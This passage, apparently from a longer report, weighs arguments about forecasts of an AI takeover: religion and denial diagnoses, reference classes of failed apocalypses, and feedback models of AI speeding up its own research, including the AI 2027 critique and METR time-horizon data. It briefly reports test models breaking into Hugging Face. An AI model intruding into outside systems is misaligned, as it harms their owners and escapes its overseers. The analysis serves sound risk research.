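Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, compared belief in superintelligence to a religion in *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), a talk he gave in Zagreb in October 2016. People still discover the talk through articles such as Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026). Cegłowski said that believers imagine building something with God's attributes, rather than starting from God, and that they expect it to be either benevolent or the Devil. He said the belief comes with urgency, appeals for money and the hope of immortality, and he counted four separate routes to immortality. He also thought that enthusiasts gain status from outlandish ideas, because accepting a bizarre conclusion shows the courage to follow an argument to the end.

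Cegłowski had eleven objections to the arguments, but he thought that even someone who could not answer them should distrust them. He imagined visitors in funny robes who come to the door with irrefutable proof that a UFO will arrive in two years. If the householder takes what he called the inside view and weighs their arguments, she cannot refute them. But she can also take the outside view, and decline to join because of the robes, the remote compound and the way they speak in unison. Cegłowski took encouragement from an old essay by Scott Alexander, who had found one crackpot history book after another convincing and concluded that he was too easily persuaded. Alexander still takes the danger from AI seriously.

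The likeness to religion is only partial. *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026) traces a century of technological doom-saying. Its author, Ben Landau-Taylor, points out that Christian millenarian movements expected Christ to bring a permanent utopia, whereas modern movements expect technology to destroy society. Yudkowsky's forecast is closer to the older pattern, because he thinks an AI with exactly the right goals would create a utopia. A writer for Religion News Service adds that prophets of destruction urge people to repent, while people who speculate about an AI apocalypse urge developers to work on alignment.

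Others blame fiction. In *Prospect*, the science writer Philip Ball traces the theme of artificial beings that threaten their makers from *Frankenstein* (1818) through Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which factory-made robots wipe out humanity, to the *Terminator* films. He thinks AI companies have exploited this tradition and groomed the public to receive their warnings with awe. Fiction may well make such warnings easier to believe, but it can't explain why alarm rose when it did. According to YouGov polling reported in *New Humanist*, the share of Britons who named AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction rose from 7% in 2022 to 17% in 2023. The first *Terminator* film was nearly forty years old by then, but ChatGPT was new, and hundreds of scientists and technology leaders had just signed a public warning about extinction.

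In The Irish Times, Mark O'Connell sets out the argument that forecasts of doom are marketing. A product that could wipe out humanity in the wrong hands must be able to do extraordinary things in the right ones, so talk of doom attracts investors. O'Connell spent months among Bostrom's circle for his book *To Be a Machine* and thought their rationalism could amount to "a kind of madness". The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz is more cautious. She told the newspaper that for some people the forecasts "might be a marketing strategy, at least in part", and that what people desire influences what they predict.

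The forecast cannot have originated as marketing. Good, Vinge and Bostrom had no AI product to sell, and Landau-Taylor writes that Yudkowsky's predictions inspired Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei to create their AI companies, so the warning is older than the companies. Marketing could still explain why some executives repeat it. But it is a poor explanation for Coxon, who resigned to accuse his employers of recklessness, or for Hubinger, who admitted that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence.

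### Denial

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks sceptics' beliefs are the ones that need a psychological explanation. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), he catalogued the reasons people give for dismissing the danger and compared them with the denial of other scientific findings. He points out that researchers and executives have careers, funding and stock options that depend on unobstructed AI development, and cites the tobacco companies that told the public for years that cigarettes were safe. He also blames optimism bias, the tendency to think oneself less likely than others to come to harm, and the threat superintelligence poses to people's self-worth, since it is hard to feel capable when a machine may soon outdo you. He suspects some researchers of "Terminator-aversion", because sensational news coverage has led them to associate every mention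 of risk with Hollywood films. Sceptics blame the same films for making people believe in the danger.

Proponents also blame the strangeness of the conclusion. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* argues that companies escape accountability for their plan to build superintelligence because the plan is so ludicrous. Gowers is rare in reporting his own avoidance: he put off reading about the risk because he feared the duties it might bring. Most of the other diagnoses come from opponents of the people being diagnosed.

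Yampolskiy applies the word "denial" narrowly, to people who reject any concern about AI, even about systems already in use. He uses "scepticism" for doubt about future superintelligence, because such systems don't exist and nobody can test them. By that standard, most people who doubt a rapid takeover are not in denial. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) uses a looser definition, under which denialists hold that AI's benefits far outweigh its risks, a conclusion somebody could reach by weighing the two.

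He is less careful with expert opinion. He defines denial as doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk, but when sceptics reply that most AI researchers are not worried, he answers that truth is not decided by vote. The LessWrong post *Yampolskiy on AI Risk Skepticism* points out this inconsistency. The consensus he has in mind is mainly that of the AI safety community, and people who think the danger is negligible rarely make a career of studying it. He also writes that an intelligent person can hardly study the best literature and remain unconvinced. On that reasoning, anyone who disagrees can be dismissed as unintelligent or badly read, so no reader's disagreement could count against the theory.

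Other writers use "denialism" for a different opinion, as Mounk does in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, which criticises journalists who portray chatbots as incompetent. Being wrong about chatbots doesn't make someone wrong about a takeover, and Pinker now admits he underestimated language models but still rejects the stories of doom. Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?* (2026) objects that the label smears thoughtful critics as mentally disordered, and proponents of the takeover forecast could object to "madness" and "religion" on the same grounds.

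These diagnoses settle little. For example, O'Connell thinks AI companies profit from proclaiming the danger, while Yampolskiy thinks they profit from denying it. Both could be right, since a firm may want investors to hear about its immense power and regulators to hear that no law is necessary. If financial interest would produce both warnings and reassurances, a reader can't use it to decide which to believe.

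### What the origin of a belief can show

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932 and a year later conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, which makes such bombs possible. Their appearance in fiction didn't make them any less real. One person might fear AI because of a film, and another might dismiss the fear because she owns shares in a chip company, but their motives would not show which of them was right. The writer in The Argument applies this rule by setting aside Yudkowsky's personality and the politics of the AI companies as irrelevant to whether humanity is heading for extinction.

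Véliz argues that panic raises the risk, because frightened people hand power to whoever promises safety. That is a reason to be careful in spreading the forecast, but it isn't evidence for or against the claim that AI systems will seize control.

The origins of a belief matter when people have only somebody's word for it. Most newspaper readers cannot check Hubinger's reasoning about alignment, so they know only that an insider is alarmed. That should raise their estimate of the odds of a takeover only if insiders would be less likely to be alarmed when there was no danger. If Cegłowski could show that the culture of Silicon Valley would produce the same alarm whether or not there was a danger, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and readers should ignore the alarm, though the written arguments would be as strong as before.

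A sceptic can accept all of this and still point out that a resemblance to past false alarms is evidence. Suppose a reader gives a rapid takeover a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. She then notices that the warning has the marks of an apocalyptic movement, and she thinks that these marks are twice as common among false alarms as among real dangers. The likelihood ratio is one half, so

$$\frac{1}{9}\times\frac{1}{2}=\frac{1}{18}$$

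and odds of 1 to 18 are a probability of about 5%. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has measured how common such marks are in either group. They do show the size of claim that a sceptic needs. A resemblance of this strength halves the probability, which is a substantial change. To bring the probability from 10% down to 0.1%, the marks would have to be 111 times as common among false alarms.

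Few of the similarities that Cegłowski listed could be evidence that strong. People who discover a real and pressing danger will also be urgent about it and ask for money, so these traits hardly separate true warnings from false ones. Matching robes would be stronger evidence against a UFO group's claims, because a real UFO gives nobody a reason to dress alike. Setting a new date every time the old one passes is also good grounds for suspicion. Halving the odds again for each similarity would largely count the same evidence twice in some cases, since movements that expect the end soon are nearly always urgent.

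### Failed apocalypses as a reference class

The historical version of the argument uses a reference class, a set of past cases from which to estimate how likely a new one is. The cases here come from Landau-Taylor's history. After the First World War, writers and politicians throughout the West feared that the next war would end civilisation, and in 1932 the British statesman Stanley Baldwin expected air power to wipe out European civilisation. After 1945 people expected nuclear explosions to end civilisation, then radioactive fallout, then nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities would block the sun. Others expected overpopulation, resource depletion, pollution or global warming to end it.

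Landau-Taylor finds a pattern in these episodes. Intellectuals describe something that could destroy civilisation in extreme circumstances, and then some of them go from saying it is possible in principle to saying it will happen soon, without justifying the step. The public waits twenty or thirty years and then loses interest. He believes that Western societies have a constant demand for such stories. Wakefield (2026), in *Frontier Panic*, similarly observes that AI has replaced climate change as the main perceived threat to the planet. But Landau-Taylor also says that each prediction needs judging on its technical merits, and that technology's power to destroy has grown since 1918.

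How much the class implies depends on who belongs to it. A simple rule due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace makes this visible. If something has happened in s of n similar cases, and the forecaster had no idea beforehand how common it was, the probability that it will happen in the next case is

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

Landau-Taylor's history contains eight popular predictions before AI, none of which came true, so the rule gives the ninth a 1 in 10 chance. An essay published by the Social Science Research Council sets the fear of AI beside a Wikipedia list of more than 200 dates on which people expected an apocalypse. Counting 200 failures instead of eight lowers the estimate to 1 in 202, or about 0.5%, a twentieth of the first figure. There is a good case for excluding most of the old prophecies, because they were made before anyone had the means to fulfil them. A writer in The Spectator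 notes that the Second World War gave people the ability to kill almost everyone within hours. But the 1 in 10 figure is also unreliable, because with only eight cases it mostly reflects the rule's starting assumption of ignorance.

Three of the eight predictions did not fail in any ordinary sense, because they concern what would follow a large nuclear war, and no such war has taken place. Landau-Taylor has evidence against the mechanism of nuclear winter, which is a better reason to doubt it than the fact that it has not happened. Smoke from the burning oil wells of the 1991 Gulf War did not rise as the models predicted, and smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 cleared from the stratosphere much faster than the models implied. MIRI's forecast is also conditional, so human survival before anyone has built a superintelligence does not count against it.

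Baldwin's prediction was partly right. The war came, bombers burned cities, and a far more destructive weapon arrived. Landau-Taylor puts the war's death toll at about seven per cent of Europe's population, which was terrible but did not end civilisation. A forecaster who treats the prediction simply as a false alarm will miss most of what it could teach.

Historical examples are also easy to cherry-pick. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander mocked people who argue that AI will be harmless because somebody once worried needlessly about coffee. He answered with dangers that people worried about too little, such as tobacco and lead in petrol. A hand-picked false alarm is almost no evidence, because anyone who looks for false alarms will find a few whether they are common or rare. Alexander noticed the same fault on his own side. He had once admired the AI researcher Stuart Russell for recalling that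 the physicist Ernest Rutherford declared nuclear chain reactions impossible less than a day before Szilard worked out how one could happen, but a single mistaken denial is equally weak evidence. To make the historical argument properly, a sceptic would have to show that needless panics outnumber neglected dangers, and Alexander doubts that anyone has done this or could.

A count of disasters also misses the dangers that people prevented. Suppose ten of twenty warnings are sound, and people act in time to prevent eight of those ten disasters. A historian who counts disasters would find two and conclude that a warning has a 10% chance of being sound, when the true figure is 50%. Landau-Taylor's own examples include acid rain and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. He regards them as proof that industrial societies can solve the problems they create, and he has a point, but governments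 had to order the changes and manufacturers had to pay for them. Such successes support sceptics who expect people to act in time against dangerous AI, but not those who think nobody needs to act.

The count of false alarms is biased in a way historians cannot correct, because nobody would survive to record an extinction. Cegłowski opened his talk with the physicists who, before the first atomic test in 1945, calculated whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. They decided that it would not. "Since we're all attending this conference today, we know they were right," he told his audience. Suppose humanity had faced ten independent dangers, each with a 10% chance of killing everyone. It would have had about a 35% chance of surviving them all, and if it had, historians would count ten false alarms out of ten. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named this bias the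 "anthropic shadow" in 2010.

Survival may still be weak evidence of safety. Survival would be certain in a world without such dangers, so by a simple calculation it favours the safe world by about 3 to 1. Some philosophers reject this calculation because nobody could have lived to observe the alternative. The blind spot also applies to fewer failed forecasts than proponents might hope. For example, *The Population Bomb* (Ehrlich, 1968) predicted mass starvation in the 1970s, which would have left plenty of witnesses. There would also be witnesses to a takeover in which AI systems seized control but left people alive.

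Cegłowski says that the physicists who calculated whether a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere could be confident because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. He compares the present understanding of minds to seventeenth-century alchemy. If he is right, neither proponents nor sceptics of the forecast can do a similar calculation to show that a superintelligence would take over or that there is a margin of safety.

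### Studies of catastrophe belief

In *End of world beliefs are common*, the psychologists Matthew Billet, Cindel White and colleagues surveyed 1,409 American adults, nearly a third of whom expected the world to end in their lifetime. Their questionnaire, developed through six pilot studies with 2,079 participants, covers how near people think the end is, whether humans or a divine power will cause it, how much control they personally have over it, and whether it will be good or bad.

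The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to read about one of five kinds of global risk, including technological risks such as unregulated AI. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, reports that people who thought the end of the world was near, or that humans would cause it, judged the risks more severe. Those who expected a divine power to end the world were less willing to support drastic preventive measures. These patterns remained after the team controlled for neuroticism, conservatism, conspiratorial thinking and religious fundamentalism. However, the survey doesn't show that beliefs about the apocalypse caused the responses, because the researchers randomly assigned only the risk each person read about.

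The results do not fit the religion charge well. Proponents mostly expect humans to cause the disaster, regard it as bad and want to prevent it, which is close to how the nonreligious participants saw the end of the world. Those participants also thought the end was less imminent than religious people did. Billet made one remark more favourable to Cegłowski, telling DW that people can tolerate threats that distress others if they believe they have a part to play in the apocalypse and that a utopia will follow. Someone who works on AI alignment in the hope of an age of abundance could take the same comfort, though Billet was not describing such people.

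*Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024) found that people who believed in the paranormal were more willing to believe an AI system's predictions about their own behaviour, and that an analytic thinking style did not protect against this. The predictions did not concern what AI might do to humanity, so the paper is less relevant to takeover forecasts than its title suggests.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants, who saw news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its present harms or about its benefits. Respondents were much more concerned about the immediate harms than about existential ones, and the catastrophic headlines did not distract them from those harms. This counts against the complaint that talk of extinction crowds out other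 concerns. It is weak evidence about the influence of fiction such as *The Terminator*, because a headline takes seconds to read, while people absorb films and novels over a lifetime.

None of these studies examined AI researchers or professional forecasters, so none tests directly whether faith, fiction or denial has shaped their opinions about a takeover. General research on rare events doesn't show who is more likely to be biased either. In 2004 Ralph Hertwig and three colleagues had some volunteers read the odds of various gambles and others learn them by trying the gambles out. Those who read the odds chose as if rare outcomes were more likely than they were, while those who tried the gambles chose as if they were less likely, partly because many of them had never seen the rare outcome occur. Someone who reads a detailed account of an AI takeover resembles the first group, and someone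 who has used chatbots every day without a disaster resembles the second, but most people who argue about AI have done both.

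## Mathematical models: can AI progress speed itself up?

A mathematical model can at least show which assumptions a forecast of rapid AI improvement depends on. People's motives and past false alarms are no guide to how fast AI will improve. On the podcast EconTalk in 2023, Tyler Cowen, the economist who reprinted Pinker's complaint, challenged proponents of the forecast to "show us your models," as quoted in *A basic economics-style model of AI existential risk*. According to the forum post *Where's the foom?*, he also asked for a refereed paper in a leading science journal that used a formal model or calibration to conclude that the risk is fairly high.

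People offered Cowen three papers: *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. These are mostly prose arguments and lists of research problems, so they did not meet his request. The blogger behind the economics-style model writes that most people worried about AI ignored Cowen. The blogger at first agreed with their reasons, which were that a straightforward argument needs no model and that a modeller has enough free choices to get any answer she likes. The worry about free choices is reasonable, but someone who argues in prose has just as many, and readers find them harder to spot.

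In 2017 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out the conditions under which automating research would make economic growth explode, and in 2023 Tom Davidson published a model of how long an AI takeoff might last. These models and their successors address only one of the four claims in the takeover forecast, that AI ability will rise very fast.

### The simplest feedback model

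Let S be the quality of AI software, measured by how efficiently it uses computing power. When S doubles, developers need half as much computing power to train a model of a given ability. Let I be all the research that anyone, human or machine, has done so far. The simplest model of an intelligence explosion has two equations:

$$S=I^{\,r},\qquad \frac{dI}{dt}=S$$

In the first equation, r determines how much software improves as research accumulates: if I doubles, S rises by a factor of 2 to the power r. The second equation is the feedback. Once AI systems do all the research, better software lets the same computers run more of them, so research accumulates at a rate proportional to S. (With suitable units, the rate equals S.)

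To double S, accumulated research has to grow by a factor of 2 to the power 1/r. Each doubling therefore takes that many times as much new research as the one before. But the AI systems now work twice as fast as they did during the previous doubling, so the time needed changes by a factor of

$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2}=2^{\,1/r-1}$$

Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If r is 2, the factor is about 0.71, so the next doubling takes a little over four months, the one after that takes three, and so on. The times shrink so quickly that their sum is finite:

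$$6+4.2+3+\dots=\frac{6}{1-0.707}\approx 20.5\text{ months}$$

In the model, S becomes infinite in less than two years. That can't happen in reality, so some limit must apply, but the model can't show whether it would apply after three doublings or thirty. If r is 1, every doubling takes six months, which is ordinary exponential growth. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so progress keeps slowing even though AI is still improving AI.

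| r | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold improvement) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | about 3 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | about 12 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | about 510 years |

The pace of progress depends on how long the first doubling takes as well as on r. If r is 2 but the first doubling takes five years, the whole infinite series of doublings takes 17 years, which would be a slow takeoff. If r is 0.8 but the first doubling takes one month, ten doublings take only about two years. r alone determines whether progress keeps accelerating, but progress that is slowing down can still be very fast for a while.

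### What r measures and how large it is

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated r in two ways. They first used the number of published papers to measure research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. Their central estimates were above 1 in all three fields, but the uncertainty ranges were wide enough to include values below 1.

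They then compared how fast software improved with how fast OpenAI's research inputs grew after late 2022. If both grow steadily, r is the ratio of the two rates:

$$r=\frac{g_A}{\epsilon\,g_K+(1-\epsilon)\,g_L}=\frac{1.1}{0.67\times1.3+0.33\times0.85}\approx0.96$$

Here the g's are continuous yearly growth rates. Software efficiency grew at 1.1, so it tripled each year, while computing power grew at 1.3 and staff at 0.85. The weight ε is the share of research money spent on computing power, which they guessed to be about two-thirds. The result is almost exactly on the threshold, so a small error in any input would change the conclusion.

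Ho and Whitfill list several such errors. A count of language papers misses the work in computer vision that inspired a technique language models rely on, and OpenAI's staff figures omit the academics whose ideas the company uses. If academic research has been growing more slowly than OpenAI's, the true r is higher than the estimate. The model also treats progress as running more copies of an AI, but most people who talk about an intelligence explosion imagine smarter AI. Unlimited copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably achieve very little.

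*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), from the research organisation Forethought, concluded that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. For later simulations with Thomas Houlden, Davidson used values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a midpoint of 1.2. At the lowest value the feedback loop dies out almost at once, while at the highest it runs away in 15 months if the first doubling takes six months. A reader of the paper on these simulations, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, feared that others would mistake its formal presentation for evidence. That fear is justified if they remember only the midpoint, but the full range makes it clear that nobody knows whether r is above or below 1.

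### Diminishing returns and scarce computers

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that sustained acceleration is unlikely because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In the best-known example, Nicholas Bloom and three other economists found that keeping chip density doubling at its regular pace took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s.

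However, r already accounts for diminishing returns, and the chip example shows that they can be severe while r stays well above 1. Chip density doubled about every two years, a growth rate of about 35% a year, while research effort grew at about 7%, so r was about 5. If chips had been able to design their successors, the growing difficulty of finding new ideas would not have stopped the loop by itself. Chip makers also needed ever more expensive factories, which design work alone could not provide. Thorstad's objection has more force if r falls as AI improves.

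*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways that could happen. First, efficiency can reach a physical limit. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Second, AI may be able to improve some parts of the work but not others. If training a model consists of two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI researchers can improve only one of them, they can at most halve the total computing power needed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates until it is limited by the parts that AI is still bad at improving.

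Scarce computing power is a more serious obstacle, because AI researchers learn mostly by experiment. In 2024, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, 90% of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development went on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. A company that suddenly had a million AI researchers would still have the same number of chips for them to test their ideas on. In the model that Ho and Whitfill treat as a baseline, research effort R depends on computing power K and labour L like this:

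$$R=K^{2/3}\,L^{1/3}$$

If K is fixed, eight times as much labour only doubles R. The loop then accelerates only if one-third of r exceeds 1, which means r must be above 3. None of Ho and Whitfill's estimates is that high. If labour can't replace computing power at all, the loop stalls whatever the value of r.

Proponents reply that better algorithms also let experiments use less computing power, so the same chips can run more of them. How much this helps depends on whether ideas that work in small experiments also work in large ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has mostly benefited large training runs. If so, better algorithms may be of little use until a company has more chips. But they also suggest that researchers may have developed algorithms that favor large runs because chips were becoming plentiful, and might find other kinds if chips were scarce.

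Attempts to use past data to measure how well labour can replace computing power have been inconclusive. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they discover. Even that might not settle the question, since few organisations can afford experiments at the scale of the largest models.

### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think the speed of AI research matters much less than either side assumes. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that AI will spread slowly, as electricity did, because organisations must change how they work before they can benefit from it. Their later summary, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, applies this argument even to AI that improves itself. They argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, so people have many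 chances to intervene after a company builds it.

Their evidence comes from how people use AI now. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan notes that 40% of American adults use generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. For tasks with serious consequences, such as predicting which defendants will commit another crime, most institutions still use simple statistical methods that are decades old. A tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers couldn't safely put thousands of unreliable cars on the road to collect data.

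The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts a much faster transition, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that the most aggressive users set the pace, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious. In one survey, 76% of doctors said they used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without involving their employers, though hospitals may be slow to buy a sepsis detector. In another, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. These results are compatible with Narayanan's figures, which measure hours rather than users. A doctor who uses AI to check one treatment plan a week counts as a user even though her hospital works almost the same way as before.

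The reply about driving is similarly that teenagers learn in a few months, so machines needed two decades because they learn inefficiently from data, and that could improve. This is a good reason not to treat the two decades as fixed, but it doesn't show that machines will soon learn as efficiently as teenagers.

The AI Futures Project's argument is strongest for the AI companies themselves. They face little regulation, know how to use AI and already use their own models for research, so slow adoption elsewhere, such as in hospitals, would not directly slow the feedback loop. It would do so indirectly if the companies earned too little to buy more chips. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a brilliant model inside a laboratory has no effect on anyone outside it. That is mostly true of benefits, but a model can cause harm before customers adopt it. OpenAI was still testing the models that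 broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027, with a numerical forecast to support it. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, the main forecasters, estimated when companies would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. None of the authors had 2027 as their median date, but they considered it plausible. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), a physicist who writes as titotal examined their reasoning and code and concluded that the model was not good enough to support the forecast.

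The simpler of the forecast's two methods uses time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in 2025. Lifland and Jurkovic started from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success and estimated how long it would take to reach the horizon of a superhuman coder. Jurkovic set that at a time horizon of six weeks, and Lifland at ten years.

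Each of them gave a probability of about 40% to an exponential curve, on which every doubling takes the same time, and about 40% to a "superexponential" curve, on which every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, so on the superexponential curve n doublings take

$$4.5\times\frac{1-0.9^{\,n}}{0.1}\ \text{months}$$

which is always less than 45. The horizon becomes infinite after 45 months wherever it starts. The doublings shrink exactly as they do in the simple feedback model when r is about 1.18, but Lifland and Jurkovic did not derive the curve from feedback. They added the effect of AI on research separately, and applied it to both curves.

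The forecasters' disagreement matters much less on the superexponential curve than on the exponential one. If a working year has 2,000 hours, a horizon of 15 minutes must double about 10 times to reach Jurkovic's six weeks and 16 times to reach Lifland's ten years. Before any help from AI research, this takes 45 and 72 months on the exponential curve, but 29 and 37 months on the superexponential one. A Reddit user made the same point by restarting the simulation from 15 nanoseconds, a 60-billionth of the real figure. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035.

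A curve with these properties needs a good justification, and titotal found little. One argument for it was that companies now release models sooner after training them. But if so, older models were finished well before their release dates, and past progress was slower than those dates suggest. Lifland agreed to remove this argument. Another was that moving from one-month to two-month tasks takes fewer new skills than moving from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal suspects the opposite for language models, because they learn from examples and the internet has far more tutorials for short tasks than for long ones. The original mathematical model also treated the 10% as certain.

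The equation for AI's help with research had a fault that shows up when it is applied to past years. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was already about 66% faster than in 2022, but Jurkovic guessed that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%.

The forecasters preferred their other method, which starts by predicting when AI will match the best people on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning tasks, and then adds time for the skills the test leaves out. Their write-up showed a curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores, but the code instead used dates they had chosen themselves. Lifland said the curve had informed their choices, though Jurkovic's preferred date was earlier than nearly the whole range given by the curve.

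titotal then fitted two different curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points. The fits were about equally good. By 2030 one of them gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Six curves, each with a plausible story about which data to trust, put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never.

This is strong evidence against the view that the data point to 2027, and equally against the view that they rule it out. Nothing in the critique of these curves supports titotal's stated confidence that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone will not work.

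Lifland, replying for himself and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, admitted some mistakes and paid titotal $500 for finding them. He maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility and that the forecast was, unfortunately, the best in the world. He first wrote that the criticisms would not move his median much, then edited the reply to say that they plausibly would. He had already prepared a revised model, which treated the 10% as uncertain and moved the median under his preferred method to 2030, about two years later than before. But it still gave about a 90% chance that progress would eventually follow the superexponential curve, and titotal thought most of the objections still applied.

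Other readers disagreed about how much a model's faults matter. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data. *The practical value of flawed models* describes trying out the code before the critique appeared and setting the probability of the superexponential curve to almost zero because it looked suspicious. Publishing the code made that possible, which is an advantage over prose. But most of the million or so people who visited the website will have seen only the graphs, and the best-known graph, which the AI 2027 authors shared as a rough illustration, did not come from the model.

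### Measurements from 2026

Time horizons have grown quickly since then. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that the horizon at 50% success had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of one hour. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more. That is at least four doublings in about 13 months, much faster than the long-term trend the most cautious forecasters had extrapolated.

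The measure has now reached its limits. METR warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and a correction to its method in March 2026 lowered recent results by up to 20%. The horizons are based on how long the tasks took skilled people who were unfamiliar with them. Experts working on their own projects would have been faster, which would have made the horizons shorter. A model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% success also fails half of the tasks that long.

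Rapid AI progress does not by itself show that AI is speeding itself up, because companies have also been spending far more. The computing power used to train models has grown four- or fivefold a year since 2010, and the leading companies have doubled or tripled their staff each year. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes separating the two causes with a "reproduction number", similar to the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic. If it is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next round of development. Progress can be rapid even when the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone notices progress accelerating.

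More direct evidence comes from people who do AI research. In a 2026 METR survey, technical workers said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's staff reported about a fourfold gain with Claude Mythos Preview. But in a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools, yet believed that the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust self-reports. Anthropic also reported that the lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, though more code does not necessarily mean more progress.

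Anthropic has not found a sustained twofold acceleration in AI progress, but this is compatible with its staff's estimates. If research effort depends on computing power and labour as in Ho and Whitfill's baseline, four times as much labour with the same chips multiplies research effort by only 4^(1/3), or about 1.6.

Cunningham and colleagues used such figures to estimate whether the loop already sustains itself, so that progress would keep accelerating even if companies added no more staff or chips. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. From past models, they estimated that doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the index. They also assumed an r of 1, which means that doubling efficiency again in the same time takes twice the research effort. For the loop to sustain itself, the extra 4.5 points must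 therefore double research productivity, which is an increase of about 15% per point.

The actual gain seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a gain of 15% a point would mean that research productivity rose roughly tenfold between the two models. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain, which is only 9% a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think even that is too high. They conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself but is getting stronger.

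That conclusion depends heavily on the value of r. Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1 because they assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research effort were both tripling each year. They also cite a 2026 estimate that efficiency is growing tenfold a year. If so, and if effort is still tripling, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7% a point, which the 9% would exceed. Another estimate they cite puts efficiency growth at only 2.5-fold a year, which would raise the threshold to 18%. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assumed, which would lower r. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months.

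AI companies could narrow this uncertainty by publishing how much computing power they use to train each model and how they divide their research budgets, as Cunningham and colleagues have asked them to do. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the loop is close to sustaining itself or well short of that.

### What faster research would mean for a takeover

None of these models covers takeover itself. Their variables include software efficiency, computing power and economic output, but not an AI system's aims or its ability to defeat people who resist. Economists have modelled how much to spend on preventing an AI catastrophe, but they use an assumed probability of catastrophe.

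Cunningham and colleagues expect any early acceleration in AI progress to be strongest in work that a computer can check quickly, such as programming and mathematics. AI could become outstanding at hacking long before it could run factories or manage thousands of human helpers, so fast progress on tests would not by itself show that AI could hold on to power. But faster research would also leave less time to find and correct misaligned aims. If r is 2 and the first doubling takes six months, the tenth takes about eight days, and any safety check that needs a month of human work would come several generations too late.

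## Scenarios: detailed stories and chains of probabilities

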